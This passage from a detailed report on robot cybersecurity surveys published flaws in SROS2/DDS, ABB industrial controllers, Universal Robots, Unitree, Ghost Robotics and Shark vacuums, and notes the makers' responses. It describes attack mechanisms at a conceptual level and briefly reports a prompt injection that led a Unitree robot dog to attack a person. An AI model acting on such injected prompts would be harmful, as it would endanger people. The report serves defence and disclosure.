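Deng and colleagues' Python version added about 4 milliseconds to each message, almost as long as Nav2's Collision Monitor takes to check a laser scan. The delays add up when messages pass through several nodes in a row. On the TurtleBots, processor use rose from 42.5 to 62.9 per cent during navigation and from 45.2 to 72.3 per cent during exploration. Deng and colleagues consider this acceptable because the processor still had spare capacity, and they expect a C++ version to be faster. They also argue that delays in cloud-based fleets are already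 much longer. This argument is reasonable for messages to a control station, but less so for messages that steer a robot around a person.

### What the maintainers have fixed

ROS 2's maintainers acknowledged the findings but adopted a smaller fix than broadcast encryption. According to the body of the study, they added instructions for revoking certificates by hand, and a complete, automatic solution did not yet exist. The abstract describes this more broadly, as the latest SROS2 version including the suggested mitigation.

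Since the Humble release of May 2022, owners have been able to add a certificate revocation list to an enclave, according to Ubuntu's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features*. The list names unexpired certificates that nodes should refuse. It protects only the robots that have received it, and someone has to update it each time a robot loses a permission.

The flaw in refreshing permissions seems to have outlasted the releases that Deng and colleagues examined. In 2025, researchers working with Humble still reported that owners had to restart nodes to apply new SROS2 files. The change logs in ROS Index's *sros2 package from sros2 repo* run to May 2026 and include Lyrical Luth, the current release. Their entries since 2022 are mostly maintenance, such as repairs to tests and Windows support, and none describes a fix for the four flaws. These logs cover only the SROS2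 tools, so they would not show whether a DDS vendor had reduced the information leak in its own software.

### One bad program on a robot

In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Xia, Gao and Shi assumed that an attacker controls only one node in a system that several parties share. The node might belong to another organisation's robot or come from a downloaded package. This is realistic, since 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined used packages from outside developers. They placed each application in a container, which separates it from the others on the same computer, so the applications communicate through topics.

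They found that a program can start a new node that does not inherit the limits on the node that started it. The new node can also use a different enclave, because an enclave's permissions apply to any node with a suitable name. In a simulated office, a cleaning robot with no permission to open the doors to two private rooms got one of the doors to open. They report that they defeated SROS2 in a similar experiment.

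If the governance file refuses programs without a certificate, a node that abandons SROS2 cannot talk to the protected nodes, so an attacker who wants more permissions needs a copy of another enclave's files. Xia and colleagues call such copies leaked enclaves and propose tying each enclave to one particular node. This would make a leaked enclave less useful, but it would not by itself cancel the old permissions of a node that uses its own enclave, the problem Deng and colleagues found.

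The other weaknesses concern topics. If two packages use the same topic name by accident, a program with permission for that topic can read or write the other package's data. Topics that many programs share on purpose can also be a problem. Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, has a topic on which several packages publish the positions of the vehicle and its parts. Xia and colleagues showed in simulation that one publisher could send false positions under another's label and shift the car's estimated location far from its real one. SROS2 checks that a node may publish on the topic, but subscribers do not normally check which permitted node sent a message. The researchers recommend authenticating the source of each message.

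Information can also leak through a non-malicious program that reads a protected topic and repeats the contents on an open one. In Autoware, a topic for displaying error messages carried details of hardware and software faults from a more restricted topic. SROS2 controls access to each topic separately and does not track data as it moves between topics.

Another weakness affects systems that still contain ROS 1 software. A program called a bridge copies messages between ROS 1 and ROS 2 topics of the same name. ROS 1 has no access control, so an attacker who can create a ROS 1 node can reach the protected ROS 2 topics that the bridge copies. In a test with a camera, the researchers intercepted its images and flipped them upside down, although SROS2 barred their ROS 2 node from doing either. Retiring the remaining ROS 1 software and the bridge would remove this weakness.

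The team wrote a tool that reads a package's code to find clashing topic names before the package is installed. On 123 packages with 539 topics, it correctly identified 92.6 per cent of the topics, with a false positive rate of about 3 per cent. The tool helps with accidental clashes, but a malicious author could probably hide a topic name from it. The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the researchers' reports on inherited limits, enclaves and the bridge, and discussed them at a project management committee meeting.

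### Stolen keys and a tampered package

SROS2 also depends on the security of the computer that stores its files. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) examines this dependence. DDS Security relies on the operating system and the encryption library being sound. An attacker who can already run malicious software on the robot may be able to use another node's credentials or, according to Xia and colleagues' description of this work, eavesdrop. Messages are still encrypted on the network, but the attacker is on the computer where the nodes decrypt them.

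Attackers can also target the tools that create the keys. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Sakib and colleagues built a tampered copy of the SROS2 package that sent newly created credentials to the attacker. The attacker could then join the protected network of a small self-driving vehicle as a legitimate participant and publish false control and camera-detection messages, which made the vehicle brake, accelerate or turn. The attack requires the owner to install the tampered package on the computer that generates the keys, so engineers should install packages only from a source they can verify. Generating keys on a computer with no network connection would also make it harder for a tampered tool to send them out.

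### Why robots run without it

Part of the reason is the work of managing keys. Anyone who holds the authority's private key can add participants and change everyone's permissions. If the owner loses the key, these changes become impossible, and a thief who copies it can make them too. The ROS 2 documentation's *Deployment Guidelines* recommends keeping this key inside the organisation and giving each robot only the public files and the enclaves it needs. The enclaves' private keys can go in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. A hospital with two robots may have nobody who knows how to do any of this. According to Ubuntu's *Robotics security*, the technology involved "may be unfamiliar to the average roboticist".

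Writing the permissions takes time as well. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues secured a simulated TurtleBot3 running Nav2. SROS2 can draft permissions automatically from a running robot, but it records only what is happening at that instant, so it easily misses a service request that lasts a fraction of a second. The engineer therefore has to turn on access control, run the robot, see which actions fail, add the missing permissions and try again. For the stockroom robot, a rarely used function such as returning to its charger after a fault might fail months later because nobody triggered it during testing.

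Owners can save effort by using wildcards, which grant access to every topic whose name fits a pattern, or by giving many nodes the same enclave, but both make the protection coarser. Nodes that run in one process have to share an enclave, so dividing permissions more finely can mean reorganising the robot's software. The researchers wrote that SROS2 had no special tools for delivering files to robots and that renewing keys and certificates needed improvement. They suggested graphical interfaces to make the tools easier to use.

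The same paper cites a survey of the ROS community in which 73 per cent of participants thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26 per cent had invested. The survey covers spending and opinions, so it does not show how many robots have SROS2 turned on. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues blame the gap partly on tools that are hard to use. They had a stake in this explanation, since they were presenting easier tools and Alias Robotics funded the work, but the steps above make it plausible.

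The extra processing load is a weaker reason, at least for small messages. When Deng and colleagues turned on ordinary SROS2, processor use on their TurtleBots did not rise significantly. But the messages in their separate tests of delay were at most 4,096 bytes. An uncompressed 640 by 480 colour image takes about 920,000 bytes, and encrypting 30 of those a second could take much more processing. Robots also differ in how much delay they can tolerate. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, points out that a four-legged robot adjusts its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second and that a 50-millisecond communication delay can make it miss a step on stairs. To find out how much load and delay SROS2 adds, engineers need to measure both on their own robot with its real traffic.

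### Does Zenoh avoid these problems?

Zenoh, the newer alternative to DDS, has its own protections instead of DDS Security. These include TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, with certificates for both ends of a connection, and access rules for the names under which programs exchange data. As with SROS2, the owner has to configure these protections. With the default ROS 2 settings, a robot that uses Zenoh accepts programs without checking their identity.

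Changing the middleware would remove the robot's exposure to bugs in DDS products. But Deng and colleagues argue that it would not fix the first three flaws they found, because these come from the design of SROS2 and not from the protocol underneath. Their reasoning partly applies to Zenoh. With any middleware, an access rule is useless if only the hostile robot's own software enforces it. A rule that other computers enforce would work better, provided the owner keeps it up to date. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues tested Zenoh, so their results do not show whether it is safer in practice.

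### Permitted messages can still be harmful

Suppose the hospital has kept its keys safe, given every node a narrow permissions file and turned on the strict setting. The navigation software still has permission to publish velocity messages, because the robot could not move otherwise. If a fault or an intruder makes it publish a command to drive forward at full speed while someone is standing in front of the robot, SROS2 encrypts the message, confirms that it comes from a permitted participant and delivers it intact to the wheel driver.

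The permissions file contains topic names. It has no entry for how fast the robot may go near a person or whether a box of medicine belongs in a particular room. Other software, with access to the robot's sensors and some knowledge of its task, has to check those things. If an LLM planner has permission to send the robot's goals, SROS2 delivers a harmful goal from the planner just as it delivers a safe one.

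## What have attacks on industrial robots shown?

Factory arms mostly run their makers' own software instead of ROS, so SROS2 does not protect them. Many makers also assumed the arms would be on a closed network with no attackers. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues took over a widely used controller through its network connection and changed how the arm moved.

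### The parts of a robot cell

Suppose a robot arm with several motorised joints welds brackets onto car bodies with a torch at its end. It stands inside a safety fence and should stop if someone enters while it is working automatically.

The robot's controller is in a nearby cabinet. In the model that Quarta and colleagues studied, a main computer runs the welding program and plans the path, and an axis computer drives the motors. A separate safety board, which users cannot reprogram, stops the robot in dangerous conditions. It is made mostly of relays and simple circuits.

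Workers control the robot with a teach pendant, a hand-held unit that looks like a rugged tablet with a joystick and an emergency stop button. In manual mode, the worker steers the arm and has to keep a switch pressed while the arm moves. In automatic mode, the robot runs a stored program unattended.

The cabinet also has network ports, because engineers load programs and monitor robots from other computers. The fence that keeps people away from the arm does not block messages sent to the controller through these ports. One car plant connects all 259 of its robots to central control systems. Some makers add a "service box", an industrial router that lets their technicians reach the robot from outside, often over a mobile phone network.

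### Taking over the controller

The team, from Politecnico di Milano and Trend Micro, bought a six-jointed ABB IRB140 arm, which can carry 6 kilograms, with an IRC5 controller. The whole installation, including its fence, cost about $75,000. They assumed an attacker who could reach the controller over a network but had no password, and did not study how the attacker would get onto the network. Most of what they needed to know was in manuals and software that anyone could download.

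ABB gave several of the flaws its own reference numbers and fixed them in updates to RobotWare, the controller's software.

| Cause | Access needed | Possible effect | Fixed in RobotWare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file-sharing service accepted system commands | Network | Bypassing the login system | 5.15.12, 5.61.07, 6.03.02 |
| A built-in account had a password that owners could not change | Network | Access to part of the file-sharing service | 6.01 |
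| Some services copied incoming data without checking its length | Network | Running the attacker's code on the main computer | 5.15.13, 5.61.07, 6.04 |

The team also found that someone without a password could read the settings and event logs of the router that ABB resold as its service box. The router's maker, eWON, fixed this flaw in firmware version 11.2s2.

Programmers had known for decades how to avoid mistakes like these. The mistakes were serious here because the main computer did not separate one program's privileges from another's, so a flaw in one service could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

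ABB told the researchers that their findings also applied to the newest RobotWare at the time. It patched or mitigated all the flaws and published an advisory before the study appeared, although the researchers noted that some flaws were hard to remove without changing how the controller starts up. Other makers' controllers have a similar structure, but the researchers warned that they don't necessarily have the same bugs.

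### Accuracy, safety and integrity

Quarta and colleagues then examined how an attacker could affect the robot's physical work. They set three requirements for an industrial robot. Accuracy means that it reads its sensors precisely and moves within an acceptable margin of error. Safety means that workers get correct information and can stop the robot quickly. Integrity means that the controller keeps badly written instructions from damaging the robot. This is narrower than integrity in computer security, which usually means that data is unaltered.

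They described five classes of attack that could break these requirements:

| Class of attack | What the attacker changes | Requirements at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Settings for how the motors correct errors | All three |
| Calibration | Stored corrections for known errors in the joint sensors | All three |
| Production logic | The program for the job | All three |
| Displayed state | What the pendant shows the worker, such as "motors off" | Safety |
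| Actual state | The real operating mode or motor state, without the worker's knowledge | All three |

In *Rogue Robots*, a longer report for general readers by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues on the same research, the last class threatens only safety. The difference is small, since an attacker who can secretly switch the robot's mode can probably also spoil its work.

### What happened to the arm

The team tested accuracy by changing one number in the control loop. For each joint, the controller computes a motor command $u$ from the error $e$, which is the difference between where the joint should be and where it is:

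$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The three gains, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, set how strongly the motor responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The team halved $K_p$ for the first joint without changing the robot's program, then ran a program that moves the tool in a straight line.

After the attack, the first joint corrected its errors more weakly, so the tool strayed up to almost 2 millimetres from its usual path. According to *Rogue Robots*, a person standing next to the arm would not have noticed. The robot also drew its line on a tablet with a stylus, and the normal and altered lines looked the same until the team magnified the recorded positions.

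The researchers altered the pendant's software so that the screen showed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. A worker who believed the screen might walk up to a robot that was about to move.

ABB replied in May 2017 that the pendant's screen is for information only and is not part of the safety system. Anyone who enters the fenced area in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the screen shows. This is a good answer if the cell is properly built. The researchers countered that some of the robot users they surveyed did not follow the standards. But the published survey answers are weak evidence of unsafe cells, because they mostly show that users had customised their safety measures, which can be legitimate.

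ABB's answer is weaker for collaborative robots (cobots), which work near people without a fence. Some also have their mode switch in software. The researchers did not have a cobot to test.

The researchers prepared false calibration data that should have driven the robot's joints past their physical limits, but safety rules and the robot's price kept them from running the test. A laboratory technician who normally operated the robot looked at the files and agreed that they would wreck it. The evidence that an attacker could destroy this arm is therefore expert opinion and the researchers' reading of the controller's code.

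### Why a small error can matter more than a stopped robot

A stopped robot is expensive. A vice president at FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has said unplanned downtime can cost up to $20,000 in potential profit a minute. But everyone in the factory notices the stoppage at once, and the damage ends when the robot restarts.

A welding robot that puts each weld a millimetre or two off keeps working, so the factory may produce weak car bodies for weeks. Nobody presses the emergency stop because nothing looks dangerous, and a safety controller that monitors speed and force won't stop the robot. Once someone finds the fault, the company has to work out which cars have it, and some may already be on the road. Quarta and colleagues point out that a poor weld in a car body could kill someone.

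*Rogue Robots* also raises the possibility of blackmail. An attacker could spoil some batches, record which ones, and demand money for the list. The manufacturer might pay if scrapping or recalling everything would cost more.

The report also explains why this would be difficult. A defect would have to get past all of the factory's product tests to reach a customer. The size of error that matters also depends on the job. An error of two millimetres can ruin a machined part, but it makes no difference when a robot stacks cardboard boxes. An attacker would need to know the product and its inspections as well as the robot, so this kind of sabotage seems more likely to come from an insider or a government than from an ordinary criminal.

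### How exposed were the factories?

In early 2017 the researchers looked for robots on Shodan and similar search engines. They found 28 entries for robots from five major makers. The five ABB entries came from three controllers, one of which let anyone in without an account. The team did not try to connect to any of them.

They also found more than 83,000 industrial routers from 12 brands, about 5,100 of which required no login. Most of these routers probably weren't connected to robots, since factories and utilities use them for many kinds of equipment, but an attacker could potentially reach a robot through one that was.

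Quarta and colleagues sent questions to 50 experts in universities and industry to find out how robot users saw the risk. Only 20 answered, more than half of whom worked with robots in academia, and some skipped questions.

- 5 of 18 said that people could reach their robot controllers from the internet.
- 5 of 18 did not control who could use the robot.
- 13 of 17 had never had their computer systems audited.
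- 9 of 17 did not consider a cyberattack on robots a realistic threat.

The researchers say the sample is too small for statistically significant results, and people who answer a security survey may differ from those who ignore it. The answers show that some users had robots on the internet and no access control in 2017, but not what share of factories did.

Factories may be slow to fix a flaw even when they know about it. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Connected Industrial Robotics*, from the American research institute SwRI, explains that manufacturers often leave equipment out of date because stopping an assembly line to install an update can cost a lot of revenue. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory* (Pogliani, Quarta and colleagues, 2019), from the Milan group, notes that factories cannot quickly replace machines whose designers trusted the network, and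 that the robot standards of the time did not properly account for attackers.

### Programs that accept coordinates from anyone

A robot with a secure controller can still run an insecure program. Each large robot maker has its own programming language, such as ABB's RAPID and KUKA's KRL. Most resemble BASIC with added instructions for moving the arm. Programs in many of these languages can also read files, exchange data over a network or load more code while they run.

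In *Detecting Insecure Code Patterns in Industrial Robot Programs*, Pogliani, Maggi and colleagues (2020) surveyed the programming languages of eight robot makers. They were mainly worried about programs that receive coordinates from another computer and move the arm there without checking who sent them or whether the position is sensible. Anyone on the network who could pose as the other computer could steer the arm.

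The team wrote a tool that traces data through a program from where it arrives to the instruction that uses it. They ran it on 22 publicly available RAPID and KRL projects that take in outside data. It found insecure patterns in 16, mostly network data that went straight to a movement instruction. The team found no project that properly checked its input. One insecure project, a small web server, could have let a visitor read files outside its own folder, and ABB removed it from its online store.

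The tool raised false alarms in one program and missed the insecure pattern in another, which links ABB robots to ROS. The sample consisted of public code, because factories keep their production programs secret, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is in factories. But programmers copy public code, and one of the insecure examples came from a forum where they ask for help.

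Programmers can reject coordinates outside the robot's normal working area. Checking who sent the data is harder because, as far as the researchers knew, no libraries for these languages offered strong network encryption. They recommended that makers add this encryption, program signatures and limits on what each program may do.

Trend Micro (2020) announced the same research and reported 40 vulnerable pieces of open-source code. Its researchers had also demonstrated that one of the languages could be used to write malware that spreads by itself, but the company did not report finding such malware in a factory. Trend Micro and the ROS-Industrial Consortium, which adapts ROS for factories, published advice on setting up robot networks securely.

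### Ransomware on a robot arm

Alias Robotics, which took part in the DDS research, demonstrated ransomware on an industrial arm in December 2019. Ransomware locks a computer or encrypts its files until the owner pays. *Industrial robot ransomware* (Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) describes the program, Akerbeltz, which targeted the UR3, a small cobot from Universal Robots. It locked the controls, showed a message on the pendant and encrypted the owner's robot programs. Installing it required physical access to the robot or a connection to the same network. The researchers did not release the code.

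The researchers presented the attack at an industry conference after, they said, the company had not properly answered their reports. When they asked its representatives in person, the representatives told them that the robot was "designed to be open". Openness helps other companies build tools and software for these arms, but open interfaces can still check who is using them, so openness did not justify leaving the flaws in place.

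Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also reported more than 300 new vulnerabilities in the UR3 and scored them with a system their own company had helped develop. That number deserves the same caution as the company's statements about the DDS flaws, but the demonstration showed that an attacker could make the arm unusable.

### A critical flaw in PolyScope 5

Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that operates the company's cobots. The company announced the flaw, which has a CVSS score of 9.8, in May 2026. The Dashboard Server, a network interface to the robot, passed the text it received to the robot's operating system without removing characters that have a special meaning there. An attacker could therefore make the operating system run commands, which is called command injection. The attacker needed no password, but the owner had to have the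 Dashboard Server turned on, and the attacker had to be able to reach it over the network.

Vera Mens of Team82, the research group of the industrial security company Claroty, found and reported the flaw. Universal Robots fixed it in version 5.25.1 and urged all customers to update as soon as possible. Owners who cannot update right away can put the robot behind a firewall, turn off the Dashboard Server if they do not use it, or accept connections only from trusted computers.

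The company also replied that its robots "are not designed to be accessible directly from the Internet" and that company firewalls normally block such access. This is a fair point about how many strangers could attack. The CVSS base score assumes that an attacker can reach the vulnerable software, so a robot on a well-guarded network gets the same score as one on the open internet, even though its owner faces much less risk.

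But Universal Robots itself warns that robots may also be vulnerable to attacks from their local network. Mens told SecurityWeek, a trade publication, that these networks "are often flat and lack proper segmentation". On a flat network, every computer can reach every other, so an intruder who takes over one office laptop could then try to attack the robots. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens also warned that the attack could spread from one cobot to a whole fleet and its connected equipment.

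Mens works for a company that sells industrial security, but the maker would have no need to advise owners to isolate their robots if all of them had already done so. The older findings of robots on the internet also show that owners do not always install them as the maker intends. The maker's reply describes how an owner should install the robot, so a factory can rely on it only after checking its own network.

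Universal Robots handled this flaw much better than the researchers say it handled theirs in 2019. It thanked Mens, published the cause and released a fix, but it still has to persuade customers to install the update. Neither its advisory nor CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) explains whether an intruder could also change the settings of the separate safety system.

### Have attackers hit a real industrial robot?

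Sources disagree about whether anyone has used the PolyScope flaw in an attack. CISA had received no reports of attacks using it when it published its advisory on 14 May. A database entry updated on 31 May, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), lists attacks as confirmed. But as of 30 October, OffSeq had found no source reporting attacks, according to its tracking page *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* (2026), which is named after the SecurityWeek article. The flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and OffSeq's sensors had recorded no attack traffic. This later evidence makes the claim of confirmed attacks doubtful, though OffSeq warns that missing evidence does not prove safety.

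No public account of an attack on an industrial robot appears to both identify the factory and explain what the attacker did to the arm. In 2019 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues knew of no malware aimed at robots except demonstrations. They also cited early results from their company's survey, in which 9 per cent of robot users had witnessed a cyberattack, but the attackers may not have been targeting the robots. Attar, an expert interviewed by the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, said that several attacks on cobots had been reported but that the details often stay private. Without those details, outsiders cannot check the reports.

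Attacks on other industrial machines are better documented. The Stuxnet virus attacked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and an attack on a German steel mill in 2014 left operators unable to shut down a blast furnace. In August 2026 the NSA, CISA and other agencies warned of attacks on Siemens programmable logic controllers, which are small computers that run industrial machinery (Kovacs 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*).

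That autumn, an attack disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets (Bosch, 2026, *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers*). Pro-Russian hackers claimed responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration that sent freezers to 50°C (Okunytė, 2026, *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems*). These cases show that some attackers can reach equipment inside a business and are willing to use it to cause physical damage. Robot controllers have similar weaknesses, so the lack of known attacks on robots may be due more to a lack of motive than to difficulty.

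A laboratory demonstration leaves out much of what a real attacker has to do. Quarta and colleagues owned their robot, connected it themselves and could keep trying without being caught. A real attacker would have to get into the factory's network, find the robot and learn what it was making, all without being noticed. On the other hand, a real attacker would not have to stop before breaking anything, as the researchers did.

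Factories may also fail to recognise an attack. If the welding robot started missing by 2 millimetres, its owner would probably suspect a worn joint or poor calibration before an intruder. A technician might then restore the controller's original settings, which would fix the welds but could erase evidence of the attack.

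## How secure are the humanoids, robot dogs and home robots now on sale?

A factory can put its robots behind a fence and a firewall and employ people to maintain both, but someone who buys a robot dog or a robot vacuum usually has only a home Wi-Fi router and a phone app. The robot moves among people, often carries a camera, and may stay connected to its maker's servers. Its security therefore depends mostly on the maker's choices about passwords, keys and updates, which the buyer cannot see.

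### Unitree in 2025

Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China, sells the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. Sabouri describes two security problems discovered in its robots in 2025. A remote-access service called CloudSail kept robots connected to the company's servers, which could have let someone into a robot without its operator knowing. UniPwn, an attack that other researchers published, worked over Bluetooth Low Energy, the short-range radio that links phones to watches, and could spread from one robot to the next.

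Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2. According to *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, from IEEE RAS, a professional society for roboticists, the UniPwn researcher Makris tried to warn the force before going public but got no answer. Unitree was more responsive, opening an official programme for reporting flaws on 19 November 2025 while it was dealing with two new ones.

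### Planting a program on a Go2

Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, and a colleague known as Ruikai spent a week looking for flaws in a Go2. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes the two they found in October 2025. Both concern a feature that lets owners write small programs for the robot and start them with a button on its hand-held controller.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509*, the affected firmware (the software a maker installs on a device) did not check who was sending such programs over DDS. Anyone on the same local network could send one without a password, and the robot would store it and assign it to a button. When the user pressed the button, the program ran as root, with full control of the robot's computer. The program stayed in place after a restart. A ROS 2 robot with SROS2 switched off has the same weakness.

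Laflamme contacted Unitree on 29 October, and the company replied the next day. The newer firmware V1.1.11 already hid the relevant topics on the ordinary Go2, but not on the Go2 EDU, the version for research and teaching. Laflamme expects that Unitree will probably leave the flaw in the EDU because of its purpose. Researchers buy the EDU to connect their own software to it, so closing the topics would remove something they paid for. DDS Security could in principle restrict the topics to the owner's programs, but the owner would then have to manage keys.

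The other flaw involved Unitree's Android app. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27510*, the robot ran programs from the app without checking their contents or whether someone had tampered with them. An attacker with access to the owner's phone could alter a saved program. An attacker could also put a malicious program in the app's community marketplace, and it would run as root on any robot whose owner imported and started it. The marketplace was the greater worry because an attacker could use it from anywhere and reach many owners with one upload.

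Unitree released firmware V1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 to fix the app flaw, nearly four months after the researchers submitted their evidence. It also tightened its review of marketplace programs. The company had mentioned a fix in December, but the researchers did not retest it. They had only one robot, but Unitree's security team reproduced both flaws, which makes the findings much more reliable.

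Reporting a flaw privately has its own risks. The researchers gave Unitree a link to their unpublished report, and within about a week someone had passed it outside the company. A researcher at a Chinese security laboratory then posted it on X, apparently without knowing it was confidential, while Unitree's users still had no complete fix.

### The G1 humanoid and Bluetooth

In August 2026 Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, the research version of Unitree's humanoid. Each could let an attacker run commands as root on the computer that controls the robot's walking. The official records list firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

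An attacker on the same local network can exploit CVE-2026-76639 without a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to three weaknesses: the robot accepted control messages from the network without authentication, it stored a fixed encryption key where any program on the robot could read it, and a feature for uploading material to its chat software could save files outside the proper folder.

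An attacker must be within Bluetooth range to exploit CVE-2026-76640. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) traces the flaw to the code that sets up the robot's Wi-Fi. That code mishandled the text it received and did not properly limit its length, which allowed a buffer overflow like those in some of the DDS products.

The Bluetooth attack is now much harder than INCIBE suggests when it describes the attack as needing no pairing or credentials. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the robot accepted a first Bluetooth message from anyone, but the Wi-Fi set-up steps required a secret key belonging to that robot. Unitree's cloud service would give the key to anyone with a Unitree account, because it did not check whether the account owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and since then an attacker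 has needed an account bound to the target robot or a copy of its key.

The cloud check did not repair the code on the robot, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that did. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme said that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not tested it. Unitree paid $6,700 in rewards for the work.

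Laflamme also called the attack "wormable", meaning that one compromised G1 could attack another within range. A test with two robots in one room showed that the attack can spread, but not how far it would spread among real owners, most of whom probably have no second G1 nearby. It would spread more easily in a laboratory or at a trade show with a dozen G1s.

### The Vision 60

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's advisory *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) covers three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found them.

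| CVE number | Cause | Access needed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | No login for the administration page and control interface | The robot's internal Wi-Fi | Watching the cameras, moving the robot, managing its sensors and sending stop commands |
| CVE-2026-12990 | The robot allows several sessions without properly checking each app | The robot's network and a modified app, during a real operator's session | Intercepting video and partly controlling the robot, unnoticed |
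| CVE-2026-12991 | No cryptographic protection of messages between operator and robot | The local network | Disconnecting the operator and preventing them from regaining control |

INCIBE had received no report of a fix when it published the advisory, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed the flaws as unfixed on 4 December. INCIBE lists no known use of the flaws in attacks, and does not state how many robots the researchers tested or how Ghost Robotics responded. Until the flaws are fixed, operators need to keep strangers off the robot's Wi-Fi, because exploiting any of the three requires access to the robot's network.

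### One vacuum's certificate

The flaw in Shark's robot vacuums was different because the attacker did not have to be near the victim. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and found the certificate that identified it to Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose servers relay messages between the vacuums and their owners. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that anyone with the certificate could send and receive messages for any Shark vacuum in the same AWS region, a group of data centres serving one part of the world.

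Anyone with the certificate from one vacuum could run commands as root on other people's vacuums. On models with the hardware, this gave access to the live camera and the stored map of the home. The vacuum also kept the Wi-Fi password in readable form. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, who called it "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The cloud service correctly identified tokay0's vacuum (authentication) but let it control other people's (a failure of authorisation).

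The researcher tokay0 tested the attack on two vacuums bought for the purpose. To estimate how many others might be exposed, tokay0 monitored one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those vacuums answered in a way that suggested they had the vulnerable command feature, but nobody took control of them.

The manufacturer, SharkNinja, had plenty of time to fix the flaw. According to Tom's Hardware, tokay0 reported it on 1 March 2026. CyberInsider reports that the company acknowledged the report but had not fixed the flaw by 13 July, when tokay0 published it. SharkNinja released a fix a week later, on 20 July. The dates suggest that publicity hurried the company, though it may have been close to finishing anyway. Publication also told potential attackers about a flaw that owners could protect themselves from only by disconnecting their vacuums. There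 is no public evidence that criminals used it.

SharkNinja fixed the flaw in the cloud, so the fix took effect for everyone without an update. A flaw in a cloud service can expose every customer at once, but one fix can also protect them all. Fixes to a robot's own software reach only the robots that install them.

### Set-up, accounts and keys

An attacker who controlled a robot's computer could command its motors as usual, and none of these attacks started with a motor or deceived an AI model. By contrast, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that researchers demonstrated a prompt injection on a Go2 at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. One flaw involved the G1's chat software, but only because the software handled uploaded files badly.

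A new robot usually has no keyboard, so the owner's phone has to send it the Wi-Fi password wirelessly. This step is a weak point because the link opens before the robot has any record of its owner. The maker can require a code printed on the robot, or a button press while it is in set-up mode, so that only someone standing next to it can begin set-up. Without either protection, a robot may accept set-up messages from anyone within radio range at any time.

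Unitree's and SharkNinja's cloud services identified the account or device that was connecting but did not check whether it was authorized to access the robot. Fortune (2026) reported a similar case that February, in which Sammy Azdoufal reached about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums with one credential.

An attacker who steals a credential that works on many robots can use it on all of them. Sabouri contrasts Unitree's robots, which have had credentials that worked across a whole fleet, with Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which has separate cryptographic keys for each machine. Makers need to issue separate credentials and also limit each one to its own robot. Each Shark vacuum had its own certificate, but every certificate had permission to reach all the other vacuums.

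Fixed keys are a problem in cheaper robots too. CISA's 2025 advisory *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes vacuums that used a built-in key for the Wi-Fi link to their base station and installed downloaded code without checking it. An attacker could have sent them malicious updates. Ecovacs lists fixed software versions for the affected models.

Modern Robotics & A.I. advises households to keep robots updated and to put them on a separate Wi-Fi network. A separate network would stop a compromised laptop from reaching a Go2 over DDS. It would not have helped with the Shark flaw, because those commands arrived through the maker's servers. It also would not stop attacks over Bluetooth, which does not use the home network.

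The pattern may partly reflect where researchers look. People who search for flaws in robots often come from web, phone or network security, and they have good tools for testing those parts of a robot. Far fewer have the skills to check the software that keeps a legged robot balanced, so the small number of published flaws in that software is weak evidence that it is secure.

### What the 2026 count shows

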